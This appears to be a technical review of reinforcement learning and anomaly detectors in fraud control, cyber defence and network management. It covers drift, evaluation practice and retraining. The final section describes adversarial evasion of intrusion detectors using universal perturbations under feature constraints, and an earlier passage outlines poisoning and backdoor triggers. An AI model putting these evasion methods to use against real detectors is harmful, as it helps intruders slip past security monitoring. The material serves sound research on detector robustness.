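# Reinforcement learning and anomaly detection in fraud control, cyber defence and network management: how they hold up under drift and attack

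## What are these systems, and what can disturb them?

Fraud control, cyber defence and network management all require more decisions than people can make by hand. Banks screen card payments, security teams monitor the traffic and machines inside an organisation, and network operators regulate how fast data moves. In each field, engineers now train programs on past records or in simulators, then use them on events that the training did not include. The conditions these programs face change over time, sometimes on their own and sometimes because a thief or an intruder changes them.

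In fraud control, a bank's system must approve or decline each card payment. In cyber defence, a program must flag each network flow (the packets that two machines exchange in one conversation) that passes a monitoring point, or let it through. After an alarm, a person or program must decide whether to repair the host (any computer on the network) it concerns. In network management, a machine sending a file must choose a rate that is high enough to use the link fully but not so high that queues build up and delay everyone's traffic.

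### Detectors and controllers

A detector scores or labels each input, and its output does not affect the next input. Intrusion detectors, for example, label network traffic as benign or as part of an attack. A controller makes decisions that change the network or process it then observes. When a program that controls sending rate speeds up, for example, the queue on the link grows, and the program's next measurement shows a longer delay. A detector's mistake on one flow therefore does not affect the next, but a controller's mistake can lead to conditions that were rare in its training, where further mistakes are more likely.

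Payment screening falls somewhere between the two. Declining one payment does not alter what the next customer buys, but it does affect the data available for training later systems. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* (Vimal and Wadhwa, 2021), a paper from the card company Mastercard, points out that a bank never learns whether a payment it declined was fraudulent. The number of unknown outcomes can be large. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pass-or-block program at eBay that was trained on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked, whose outcomes nobody can observe.

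Banks can also combine the two kinds of program. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) proposes a system in which one model gives each payment a fraud score and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the cut-off above which the bank raises an alert. The system beat fixed cut-offs on net fraud savings and on measures of customer service.

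### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most total reward over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes the parts of this process. The agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a numerical reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for picking actions from what it observes is called its policy, and is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

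Published designs apply the same scheme in all three fields. Vimal and Wadhwa built one for payments. Le and Stadler (2025) addressed host repair in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, using CAGE-2, a widely used simulated network in which a defender protects 11 hosts against a scripted intruder. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025) describes an agent that controls sending rates by adjusting the congestion window, the amount of unconfirmed data a sender may have in transit.

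| Decision | State | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or decline a payment (Vimal and Wadhwa) | Details of the payment; recent rates of missed fraud and of wrongful declines | Approve; decline | Gain or loss tied to the logarithm of the amount, plus a bonus for keeping both error rates low |
| Repair a host (Le and Stadler) | The intruder's access to each host; services running; services the intruder has scanned | Analyse; place a decoy service; remove malware; restore the host; do nothing | Costs only: for the action, for each compromised host, for interrupted service |
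| Set a sending rate (*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm*) | Congestion window; round-trip time of a packet | Hold the window; cut it slightly; raise it moderately; raise it sharply | Weighted throughput minus weighted delay |

The reward is the designer's only specification of the agent's goal, so its values matter. In the Mastercard design, the agent gains 0.02 times the logarithm of the amount for approving a genuine payment and loses the full logarithm for approving a fraudulent one. One missed fraud therefore cancels out fifty correct approvals of the same amount. This ratio reflects the cut of roughly 2% that a card-issuing bank keeps. A careless reward can produce a policy that scores well but is useless. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network defender that locks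 every account.

Because actions have delayed effects, the agent maximises the discounted return rather than the next reward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps ahead, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose that restoring a host carries a penalty of 1, and that leaving an intruder on it carries a penalty of 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0, the agent compares 1 with 0.1 and leaves the intruder in place. The textbook calls such an agent "myopic". With γ = 0.95, the discounted penalties for leaving the intruder there indefinitely add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, so restoring the host carries the smaller penalty. Le and Stadler could set γ to 1 because their simulated attacks end after a fixed number of steps.

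The theory rests on the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A state consisting of a congestion window and a round-trip time may not meet this requirement, because two senders can observe the same two values while one queue is filling and the other is draining.

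Payments raise a different problem. In the Mastercard design, the agent's decision affects only the two running error rates in the next state, and the rest comes from the next payment in the file. McFadden and colleagues warn that treating independent cases as a sequence can teach an agent connections that do not exist. For such tasks they recommend contextual bandits, a simpler method related to reinforcement learning that treats each decision separately.

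### When the intruder's position is hidden

A defender on a real network sees alarms rather than the state in the table. Researchers call this partial observability and model it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state still drives what happens but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. *Ask the Expert* (2026), which also uses the CAGE simulations, describes the defender's observations as delayed and partial. They come from host alerts and network measurements that reflect the consequences of a break-in, and the defender has to infer where the intruder is.

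In CAGE-2, when the intruder breaks into a host and the alarm system misses it, Le and Stadler's defender receives the same signal as for a harmless-looking scan, but the right response depends on what the alarm system missed. Removing malware evicts an intruder who has an ordinary user's access, but one with administrator rights stays until the defender restores the whole host, which also deletes any decoys there.

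The textbook remedy is a belief, a probability for every possible state, which the defender updates at each step:

bₜ(s) ∝ P(oₜ | s) × Σₛ′ P(s | s′, a) bₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum on the right updates the old belief to account for the action a and whatever the intruder may have done since. The first factor then gives more weight to states that make the new observation oₜ likely. Suppose the defender puts a 10% chance on the intruder holding a certain server, and an alarm appears there 80% of the time if the intruder holds it and 5% of the time if not. After an alarm, the chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

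This is easy to calculate for one server. CAGE-2 has roughly 10³⁹ states, so Le and Stadler approximate the belief with a particle filter, a limited sample of guesses about the true state that the program keeps revising. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) also has the defender keep a belief, but for operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Other designers give the policy a stack of recent observations or give the neural network an internal memory. Many do neither, and McFadden and colleagues found the problem wholly or partly unaddressed in 40 of the 66 security studies they reviewed.

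### Scores, thresholds and labels

An anomaly detector scores how far an input departs from what it has learned to treat as normal, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. One common method, the Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. It takes few splits to isolate an unusual payment and many to isolate an ordinary one, so payments isolated sooner get higher scores. The method doesn't need labels showing which past payments were fraudulent.

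A supervised classifier needs examples labelled as fraud or genuine, or as attack or benign, and learns what separates the two groups. When the labels are good and the future resembles the past, this is usually the stronger approach, because the classifier learns what fraud looks like, while an anomaly detector learns only what is rare. An anomaly detector may therefore flag a cardholder's first holiday abroad but miss a thief who buys groceries at the victim's usual shop. However, it has some chance of catching an attack that nobody has seen before, which a classifier may assign to whichever known group it most resembles. An intrusion detector can use either method.

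Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent traffic. Axelsson (1999) observed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The false-negative rate, the complement of the detection rate, is the share of malicious cases that pass as benign.

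### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the share of bad cases, or in which inputs count as bad. Here x is what the system observes about a case, and y is whether the case is bad. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes the kinds of drift according to which probability involving x or y changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while the meaning of each input stays the same. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured it in a public set of real online payments by comparing the first 60%, in date order, with four later blocks of 59,054 payments each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later blocks.

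Prior-probability shift is a change in P(y), the share of bad cases, while bad cases look the same as before. Across Ozechi's four blocks, the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.49% and then to 3.13%, then rose to 3.75%.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the chance that a given input is bad. Suppose small gift card purchases have always been harmless, and then a gang starts using them to test stolen card numbers. The payments look the same as before, but some are now fraudulent. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), on network attacks, concludes that such a change can invalidate a detector's dividing line while the observed data look unchanged. Only labels reveal the change, and fraud labels arrive weeks or months late, when cardholders dispute a charge. For declined payments, they never arrive.

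Ozechi also looked for concept shift and found none that was statistically detectable. One of his tests measured whether a program could tell earlier payments from later ones more accurately when it had the fraud labels. Fewer than one payment in twenty was fraudulent, so the labels could add little accuracy even if fraudulent payments had come to look somewhat different. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large change than against a modest one.

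*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines drift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y. It notes that the kinds of drift overlap, and real drift is rarely of only one kind. The paper also sorts drift by pace. In abrupt drift, a new pattern replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, as when customers move to a new payment app. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. Usage varies, and "concept drift" can mean any change in the joint distribution or only a change in P(y|x).

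A controller's environment may also begin to respond differently to the same action, a change these three probabilities do not describe. For example, if a connection moves to a route with less capacity, a window that used to fill the link will now overfill it.

### Where an opponent can act

An opponent can produce any of these changes on purpose. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides attacks on learned systems into those made during training and those made after deployment. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy.

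Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained system misjudges it. The opponent is limited by domain constraints, the rules an altered input must still obey to be real traffic or a real transaction. A disguised payment must still move money to the thief, and a disguised attack must still work. Many experiments ignore these constraints. The 2023 survey *On the Robustness of ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* separates studies that alter the traffic from studies that alter the summary numbers a detector computes from it, such as average packet size. It calls altering the summary numbers impractical in real settings, since the detector computes them itself. Studies also differ in how much they let the opponent know about the model, from every detail ("white-box") to nothing ("black-box").

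A second way to attack these systems, used mostly against controllers, is to change the conditions around them. A rival might send bursts of data over a shared link without altering the controller's measurements. The delays it records are real and it responds to them as it learned to, so checking the inputs for tampering would find nothing.

Poisoning means corrupting the data, labels or rewards that a system learns from. NIST calls it label flipping when the opponent can change only the labels. Fraud labels are somewhat exposed to this because they begin as customer complaints, and some customers lie. According to the 2023 survey, poisoning is generally hard to carry out against network intrusion detectors, but easier where the detector keeps learning from live traffic or where many parties contribute to its training.

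A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, so that the system performs as expected. An ordinary accuracy test will therefore usually miss the backdoor. An opponent with deeper access, such as a supplier of the trained model, could alter the policy directly.

### Why rare attacks make alerts unreliable

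Bad cases are rare in all of these settings, so false alarms can outnumber real detections even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1,000 of one million network flows (0.1%) are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign flows. It flags 990 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign flows, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 990 / 10,980, or 9%. An analyst would have to open about eleven alerts to find one attack, and a controller that repaired a host at every alert would interrupt about ten healthy machines for each compromised one.

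Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9.1%, whereas making half the alerts correct would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Axelsson made the same argument for intrusion detection with a more extreme example, in which 20 of a million daily log entries belonged to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 entries would make only two thirds of alerts correct, and a rate of one in 1,000 would make about 2% correct. He expected security staff to stop looking at the alarms well before the share fell that low. Card fraud is also rare. One dataset that Vimal and Wadhwa used holds 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, and the 99% detector above would reach a precision of about 15% on it.

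If benign traffic drifts so that the false-alarm rate doubles to 2%, false alerts rise to 19,980 and precision falls to 4.7%, even though the detector catches as many attacks as before. Precision also falls to 4.7% if the false-alarm rate stays at 1% and attacks become half as common. An operator who watches only precision therefore cannot tell whether the detector has got worse or attacks have become rarer.

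Movements of this size occur in practice. Qu and colleagues measured eBay's existing production model each month at the setting that catches about 80% of fraud by value. Its precision by value fell from 61.27% in April 2026 to 19.27% in May, which they attribute to the changing mix of fraud. For every dollar of fraud stopped, the model would have blocked about 63 cents of genuine payments in April and $4.19 in May.

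## How much accuracy do detectors lose when traffic changes?

The eBay figures came from a model in live use, handling new payments every month. Most published scores for intrusion detectors come from an easier test. Researchers shuffle one dataset, train on perhaps 70% of the records and test on the rest, so both parts cover the same days, network and attacks.

### Why a random split hides drift

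One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Shuffling puts some of them in the training data and some in the test data, so a model can score well by recognising near-copies of its training flows. Shuffling also lets the model train on traffic recorded later than some of the test traffic. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in malware detectors and warns that a single variant of a malware family in the training data may be enough for a detector to recognise many others in the test data.

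One study's rules for a fair test require every training sample to be older than every test sample, the benign and malicious test samples to come from the same period, and the share of malware to match real use. In tests that followed these rules on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, the performance of well-known detectors could drop by up to 50%.

To compare detectors over a whole period, they use the area under time (AUT), which averages a score across successive months:

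AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2

Here Pₖ is the score in month k of N. The score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught, so it is high only when both are. A detector whose monthly F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 has an AUT of 0.7.

Network intrusion detectors can also score lower on attack campaigns that were not in their training data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reran standard tests on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of about 2.8 million flows. With a random 70/30 split, the best model reached an F1 of 0.997. When Campos instead held out one whole attack campaign at a time from training, the best F1 fell to 0.596, and that model missed 53% of attack flows. Faulty records account for much of the fall, since the same test on a corrected version of the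 dataset gave an F1 of 0.949. The stricter test also used shallower decision trees and rebalanced training data, so the split was not the only difference.

### One dataset, three ways of splitting it

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (June 2026) kept the data and models fixed and changed only the train-test split. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains ten days of traffic from a test network. After cleaning, it had 875,951 flows in 15 classes, one for benign traffic and 14 for different kinds of attack. Three models classified each flow. They were a random forest (many decision trees that vote), LightGBM (trees built in sequence, each correcting the ones before) and a small neural network. The table gives their macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign traffic.

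| Split (60% training, 40% test) | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Earliest flows of each class for training, latest for testing | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| One cut in time across all traffic | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The test network ran different attacks on different days, so splitting the data at a single point in time left seven attack types out of the training data. The models recognised none of them. When training included every type, scores on later flows fell by at most 0.02, and the neural network's score rose slightly. The paper therefore attributes the large drop to unseen attacks rather than to gradual change in familiar ones. As a check for leaked answers, models trained on scrambled labels scored 0.065, about what guessing among 15 classes would give.

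Part of the collapse was inevitable, because a model cannot name a class that was absent from its training data. A security team would care more about whether an attack raised an alert than whether it was named correctly, but most attacks raised no alert. The random forest flagged only 0.11% of benign flows. With benign traffic recognised that well, a macro-F1 of 0.021 is possible only if the model classified at least four attack flows as benign for every flow that really was benign. It was also confident in these answers, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.002 under the random split to 0.734.

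The finding that accuracy drops little with time alone is weaker than it looks. Where an attack ran for only part of a day, its "latest" flows may come from the same session as its earliest. Ten days are also too short to show how an attack changes over months. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues more generally that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however one splits it. The order in which researchers join the recorded files also matters, since *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that reordering the records of CIC-IDS2017 before splitting them changed the measured result.

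A second experiment, in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), avoids the naming problem by measuring only whether a model raised an alert. It used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and a threshold set to flag 1% of benign flows. With a random split, four models each caught at least 99.9% of attack flows. The three models that Zaro retested on later flows from known attack families caught between 96.2% and 99.8%. Detection fell much further when one family at a time was removed from training. Average detection of the missing family was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost (another sequence of trees), and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. Anomaly detectors, for which every attack is new, did not close the gap between known and missing families.

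Later benign traffic did raise the false-alarm rate, from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. In the earlier example of a million flows, a rate of 1.6% would cut precision from 9% to 5.8%. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) measured a similarly modest loss in a related task, identifying the kind of traffic in a flow, where scores were at least 3.5% higher on random splits than on time-ordered ones.

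### Moving to another network

A cross-network test trains a detector on one network's traffic and tests it on another's. The June study trained a random forest on the 2018 dataset's benign traffic and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target. It then tested the model on two capture days from CIC-DDoS2019. Some measurements have different names in the two datasets, so matching names directly found only 24 shared features. Matching synonyms as well raised this to 45.

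The forest did worse than chance on both days. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guesses, was −0.043 and −0.078. It labelled almost everything benign, although about 97% of the flows were attacks. To measure how far the inputs had moved, the study used the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of old and new values that fall in range i. If values were once split evenly between two ranges and are now split 20 to 80, the index is 0.42. By convention, an index of 0.25 or more counts as severe, and 36 of the 45 features reached that level. The share of benign flows had also fallen from about 38% to 3%. Because the only attacks in the second dataset are DDoS, while the first contains a mixture of attacks, the test measures a change of task as well as drift.

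The study then readjusted the model's probabilities, without retraining it, using labels for the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of the new traffic. Confidence came to match accuracy closely on both days. The correlation never rose above 0.26 on one day, but on the other it reached 0.71 with labels for 1% of the traffic, or about 12,000 flows. The model had already ranked attacks above benign flows that day, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. An operator who checked only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the model had recovered on both days. Even the better result came with false alarms on 18% of benign flows, far too many for a network where attacks are rare.

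Detectors sometimes keep more of their accuracy on a new network. CIC-IDS2017 and the 2018 dataset come from different networks but share most of their attack tools. In Campos's tests, a random forest trained on the 2017 data scored an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data, while XGBoost scored 0.381. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, they scored 0.459 and 0.274. The best model trained on the 2018 data scored 0.767 on campaigns held out of its training, slightly below the random forest's 0.776, which suggests that a new campaign can lower a detector's score as much as a new network can.

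Industrial networks show similar losses. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites drops of up to 30 points in macro-F1 when models move between datasets from industrial devices. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the model that did best within a dataset scored much lower when tested on another, though the two datasets shared only seven features.

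### Signals of drift

The most direct sign that traffic has changed is a change in the detector's own error rate. Programs such as ADWIN and KSWIN compare recent errors with earlier ones and raise an alarm when they differ. They need the true label of every record soon after it arrives, so they can't be used where labels come late, as in fraud control.

Input statistics such as the PSI need no labels, but they can raise an alarm over a change that does not affect the detector's decisions, and they miss concept shift.

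*Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects drift by tracking how much each feature influences the model's decisions. The program estimates this influence for each batch of 1,000 records, for instance by shuffling a feature's values and counting how many decisions change. It then compares the most influential features with those of a reference batch. The drift score is the average relative change in their importance, where a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 counts as a 75% change. Analysts can therefore also see which features contributed to an alarm. Because the score depends only on inputs and predictions, it would miss a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs do not.

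A test of the explanation-based method used NSL-KDD, a revision of a 1999 dataset, arranged so that unfamiliar traffic arrived abruptly and the original kind later returned. Among the error-based programs, KSWIN reacted fastest but raised a false alarm, and ADWIN took longer. The explanation-based method also raised its alarm a little late. It compares the latest seven batches with earlier ones, and replacing all seven takes 7,000 new records.

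Two detectors that learned from every record needed every record labelled, and reached average accuracies of 98.9% and 97.8%. When they learned only for three batches after each alarm, they needed just 5.4% of the labels, but their average accuracies fell to 96.6% and 93.3%. This means they made roughly three times as many errors.

### Ways to adapt

Retraining on recent, labelled data is the standard remedy. Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *REFINE*, using streams built from CIC-IDS2017 in which new traffic patterns abruptly replace the old ones, which later return. The detector is tested on each batch of 20,000 flows before the labelled batch becomes available for training. A random forest that never retrained fell from an F1 of 100% to 39.9% during the drift. A version that replaced trees only after a drift alarm scored 98.6%, and one that retrained on every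 batch scored 96.2%.

When the old traffic returned, the alarm-driven version scored 99.2% and the constantly retrained one 92.4%. Costa and colleagues attribute the gap to forgetting. A sliding window, which discards the oldest samples at each retraining, carries the same risk, though it limits the computation needed and stops old data from outnumbering new. On a second dataset, the static forest's F1 fell to zero while its accuracy stayed at 90%, because nine in ten flows were benign. These experiments made the drift as severe as the data allowed and supplied every label immediately, whereas a live system would have to wait for labels.

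Labelling everything is rarely practical, so many systems ask analysts to label only selected cases, a practice called active learning. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested active learning on 1.5 million Windows files in monthly batches, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. A random forest that was never retrained caught 56.6% of malware on average, and one retrained on every label caught 86.7%. When only the 10% of files the model was least certain about were labelled, it caught 85.5%, compared with 79.0% when a random 10% were labelled.

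Retraining with very few labels was unreliable. With labels for 1% of files, results ranged from 55.7%, slightly worse than no retraining, to 69.0%, depending on how the program chose the files. Retraining on the model's own confident guesses, without an analyst, did worse than no retraining because it reinforced old mistakes. Such guesses helped only when combined with a few real labels, an approach that *CITADEL* (2025) also takes for Android malware.

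A detector can also hold a case for an analyst instead of classifying it. This takes analyst time and delays the user's file, and it helps only if the detector's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this on ten Android malware detectors over 30 months, repeating each test with five random starting points. For most detectors, setting aside the apps with the lowest confidence lowered F1 on the rest. After drift, these detectors assigned high confidence to their wrong classifications, so analysts received apps that would have been classified correctly, while the misclassified apps went unreviewed.

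F1 declined over time for all ten detectors, even though they received between 50 and 400 new labels a month. The rate of decline depends heavily on the data. Herzog and colleagues found a mild decline on one of three older datasets and none on the other two. Malware researchers can make such comparisons because their datasets cover years. *LAMDA* (2025), for example, holds over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

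### A detector trained by reinforcement learning

A malware detector can classify a program, hold it back or request a label. These actions have different consequences, which makes reinforcement learning a natural candidate for choosing between them. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) built an Android malware detector on this idea in *DRMD*. They cite estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. Eighty out of 10,000 is under 1%, the range in which Minnei and colleagues found retraining unreliable.

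Each app is a separate one-step task, as in the contextual bandit described earlier. The agent observes the app's features and either classifies it as benign or malicious, or rejects it. Rejected apps go to an analyst, and some versions use the analyst's labels in the next round of training. After training on the first year of data, the agent updates on a sliding window of the 5,000 newest samples.

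The agent's reward is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. These amounts are ten times larger for malware, because about one app in ten is malicious, and they grow with the app's date so that recent samples count for more. The reward for rejecting an app depends on the label the agent would otherwise have given. Ignoring the date adjustment, the reward for rejecting a malicious app is −100 if that label would have been right and 1 if it would have been wrong. A fixed penalty can be added to discourage rejection.

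Under this formula, choosing the opposite of the agent's preferred label always gives a higher reward than rejecting the app. The agent gets −10 instead of −100 when its preferred label is right, and +10 instead of +1 when that label is wrong. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore never reject anything. The trained agents rejected from about 3 to 947 apps a month, depending on the setting, which seems to be due more to imperfect training than to a balance set by the reward.

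McFadden and colleagues ran the tests in time order on two datasets, 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and 159,839 from 2021 to 2023. On each, the agent used either 10,000 features or a compact set of 379. The baselines were a linear classifier, a small neural network, and the agent's own network trained by ordinary supervised learning. The agent's average lead over the best baseline in each setting was 5.18 ± 5.44 AUT points out of 100 for classification alone, 14.49 ± 12.86 with rejection, and 10.06 ± 10.81 with both rejection and new labels, where ± shows the spread across settings. Each setting was run only once, so the variation between repeat runs is unknown.

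New labels had a larger effect than the choice of learning method. The next table shows the results without rejection, averaged over the four combinations of dataset and feature set. Both sides of the comparison used the same rule to choose which apps to label.

| New labels per month | DRMD, average AUT | Best baseline, average AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| 50 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 59.2 |
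| 200 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| 400 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Fifty labels a month raised the scores of both DRMD and the baselines by about nine points, more than DRMD's lead at any labelling budget. At 400 labels, DRMD no longer led. Letting the agent choose which apps to have labelled could also hurt its performance. On the older apps with the large feature set, a high penalty for rejection left it with fewer than three new labels a month, and it finished 3.9 points behind the best baseline.

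DRMD's leads with rejection should also be read with care, because rejection greatly reduced some baselines' scores. On the newer apps with the compact features, setting aside the 400 least certain apps a month lowered the best baseline's score from 33.9 to 14.3, while DRMD's rose from 44.4 to 51.5. Most of the 37-point lead came from the baseline's drop, the same failure that Herzog and colleagues describe. When DRMD used its own reject action without new labels, its lead averaged 33 points with the compact features but only about 4 with the large set.

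A further experiment, which added the parts of the design one by one, suggests that the gain in plain classification came mostly from the tenfold weight on malware. With a small network and equal rewards for every app, the agent scored below the best baseline in all four combinations. Once date scaling and the malware weight were added, it scored above the best baseline in all four, and nearly all of the improvement came when the malware weight was added. Widening the network's layers later lowered one score from 68.7 to 60.8, a bigger change than the average lead of 5.18 that the paper reports for classification alone.

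Giving malware more weight does not require reinforcement learning. Here the correct label of every training app is known, so the reward for each classification is known too, and a supervised program could minimise the same weighted errors directly. DRMD outperformed a supervised version of its network, but that version used the standard, unweighted training objective, so the advantage could come from reinforcement learning, the weights or both. McFadden and colleagues did not test a supervised version that also counted errors on malware ten times, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

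## Can an attacker disguise traffic from a detector trained by reinforcement learning?

DRMD treats each app as a separate one-step task, whereas several intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning link unrelated flows into a sequence. These detectors are mathematically close to ordinary classifiers, although the sequence makes them look like controllers. The methods that fool ordinary classifiers also work on them.

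### Labels as actions

*Analysis of Anomalous Behavior in Network Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one such scheme, called a classification Markov decision process. The state is the set of measurements for one flow, the actions are the possible labels, and the reward depends on whether the chosen label is right. The agent then moves to another flow, which is the next state.

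Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector of this kind at the universities of Warwick and Swansea in order to attack it. They used two days of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with 76 features per flow. At each training step, the program draws two flows at random, labels the first and treats the second as the state that follows. A neural network estimates a value Q for each label, meaning the total reward to expect after choosing it. Training moves that estimate towards a target:

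target = r + γ max Q(next flow, a′)

Here r is the reward for the current label, and the maximum is over the labels a′ available for the next flow. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.001. If the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, Q cannot exceed about 1.001, so the second term adds at most about 0.001 and the target is almost r. The value of the label "malicious" then settles at the average reward for choosing it, which is the probability that a flow with those measurements is malicious. A supervised classifier trained to minimise squared error estimates the same probability.

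A larger γ would not make the task sequential. The next flow is drawn at random whichever label the agent chooses, so the future term adds the same average amount to the value of each label. With γ = 0.9 and a perfect detector, the right label would be worth 10 and the wrong one 9. The difference would still be 1, but the network would have to learn it from larger, noisier numbers.

Zhang and colleagues justify the scheme by arguing that the flows are relatively independent. In their review of security studies, McFadden and colleagues treat such independence as a violation of the Markov assumption. The contextual bandit they used in DRMD avoids the problem because it has no next state. Switching the Warwick and Swansea detector to a bandit would mean lowering the discount factor γ from 0.001 to 0, so the invented sequence probably did little harm there.

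In use, the detector is a neural network that takes a flow's measurements and returns a label. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a supervised network trained on the same flows, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning makes a detector easier or harder to fool.

### One change for every flow

An attacker who wants to pass as benign adds a change, or perturbation, δ to a malicious flow's measurements x. Researchers usually bound its size. Zhang and colleagues first scaled every feature so that its values ran from 0 to 1, then required that

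maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

for values of ε up to 0.04. No feature could therefore move by more than 4% of its range.

Most attacks of this type compute a new δ for each flow. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every flow, chosen to make the detector misjudge as many flows as possible. The attacker can compute it in advance, which helps when traffic has to go out quickly.

Network measurements also have to obey domain constraints, because many of them depend on one another. Suppose a client sends 10 packets totalling 5,000 bytes in two seconds. If the attacker pads them to 6,000 bytes, the average packet size must rise from 500 to 600 bytes, and the client's data rate from 2,500 to 3,000 bytes per second. Zhang and colleagues divided the features into three groups to enforce such rules:

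| Group | Features | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Packets sent in each direction; bytes sent in each direction; duration (5 features) | Must stay within the range found in the dataset |
| Dependent | Packet and byte rates, average sizes, ratio of replies to requests (8 features) | Recomputed from the first group |
| Fixed | Everything else (63 features) | No change |

The attacker in this study had white-box access to the detector and a sample of its training data.

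### How well the attack worked

Before the attack, the detector labelled 99.78% of test flows correctly. The split gave the training and test data the same mix of labels, and this kind of test hides drift.

The two standard methods used for comparison were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a change for each flow in one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which uses many smaller steps. The constraints reduced BIM's effect by more than 50%, so studies that let every feature vary freely probably overstate the danger.

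With the constraints in place, both methods raised the false-negative rate to about 40% at the largest permitted changes. A simple universal perturbation did about as well. The strongest universal perturbation raised the rate to about 90% at ε = 0.03. It used a different objective, which was to make the network respond to an altered flow much as it would to the perturbation alone.

One change applied to all flows worked better than the changes FGSM and BIM computed for each flow. Under the same limits, the best separate changes are always at least as effective as the universal one, since the attacker could use the universal change for every flow. The FGSM and BIM searches must therefore have missed effective changes that were available, so a detector that withstands both methods may still be easy to fool.

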